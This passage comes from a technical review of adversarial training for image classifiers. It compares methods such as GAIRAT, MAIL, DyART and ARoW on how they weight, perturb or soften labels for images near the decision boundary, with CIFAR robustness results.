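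These gains are modest but hold under AutoAttack. They also show that methods that train near the boundary need not have MMA training's large deficit. The two methods differ in their soft boundary, search and loss, so we can't attribute DyART's success to its example weights from this comparison. With generated training images, DyART reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best networks, which are larger, have much higher robust accuracy.

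### More weight or gentler treatment

GAIRAT, MAIL and DyART all give vulnerable images more influence. Other methods make the training task easier for these images. FAT and MMA use smaller perturbations for images close to the boundary, and RAAT, the 2026 robust alignment method, cuts the perturbation to a tenth for its boundary images. Temporal ensembling instead discourages overconfident predictions, on the grounds that a one-hot label assigns too much certainty to an image the network can barely classify.

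The better evidence for extra weight comes from methods that apply it mildly. Yang, Kong and Kim's ARoW multiplies the TRADES penalty by 2 · (1 − p_y), where p_y is the correct class's probability at the attack's endpoint. An image with p_y = 0.1 therefore gets nine times the penalty of one with p_y = 0.9. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.42% for ARoW and 29.07% for TRADES. ARoW also slightly softens the labels of clean images, as opponents of extra weight recommend, so part of the gain may come from that.

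One alternative weight function that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested in MAIL-TRADES was max(0, γ · (PM − β)), which gives no weight to images whose PM is below the threshold β and more weight to safer ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.60% to 43.40%, so training can't give zero weight to all the images that the attack fools.

The 2026 experiment behind RAAT seems to contradict this, since removing the perturbation for boundary images barely affected robustness, but there were probably few such images. Reducing the perturbation for the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness. This is evidence against GAIRAT's assumption that secure images need little further training, and it is consistent with GAIRAT's loss of robustness under AutoAttack. Images with intermediate margins may be the most useful, but nobody has established this.

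The 2025 work on RPAT supports gentler treatment less directly. Its penalty applies to every image, so its gains don't show that images near the boundary need less weight. Temporal ensembling has the same limitation because it changes the targets for all images.

A method can set an image's weight, the size of its perturbation and the certainty of its label separately, so it can increase one while reducing another. GAIR-FAT does this by combining large weights with early stopping. This improved robustness to PGD when the training attack continued for up to six steps past the boundary, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from the weights when the attack stopped sooner. They didn't test GAIR-FAT with AutoAttack.

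The two approaches conflict most clearly on mislabelled images. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a good classifier disagrees with the label before any attack begins. GAIRAT then assigns the image κ = 0 and the highest possible weight, and training pushes the boundary the wrong way. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL may be more sensitive to such errors than ordinary adversarial training. A softer label would limit the damage, but a smaller perturbation would leave the wrong label in place.
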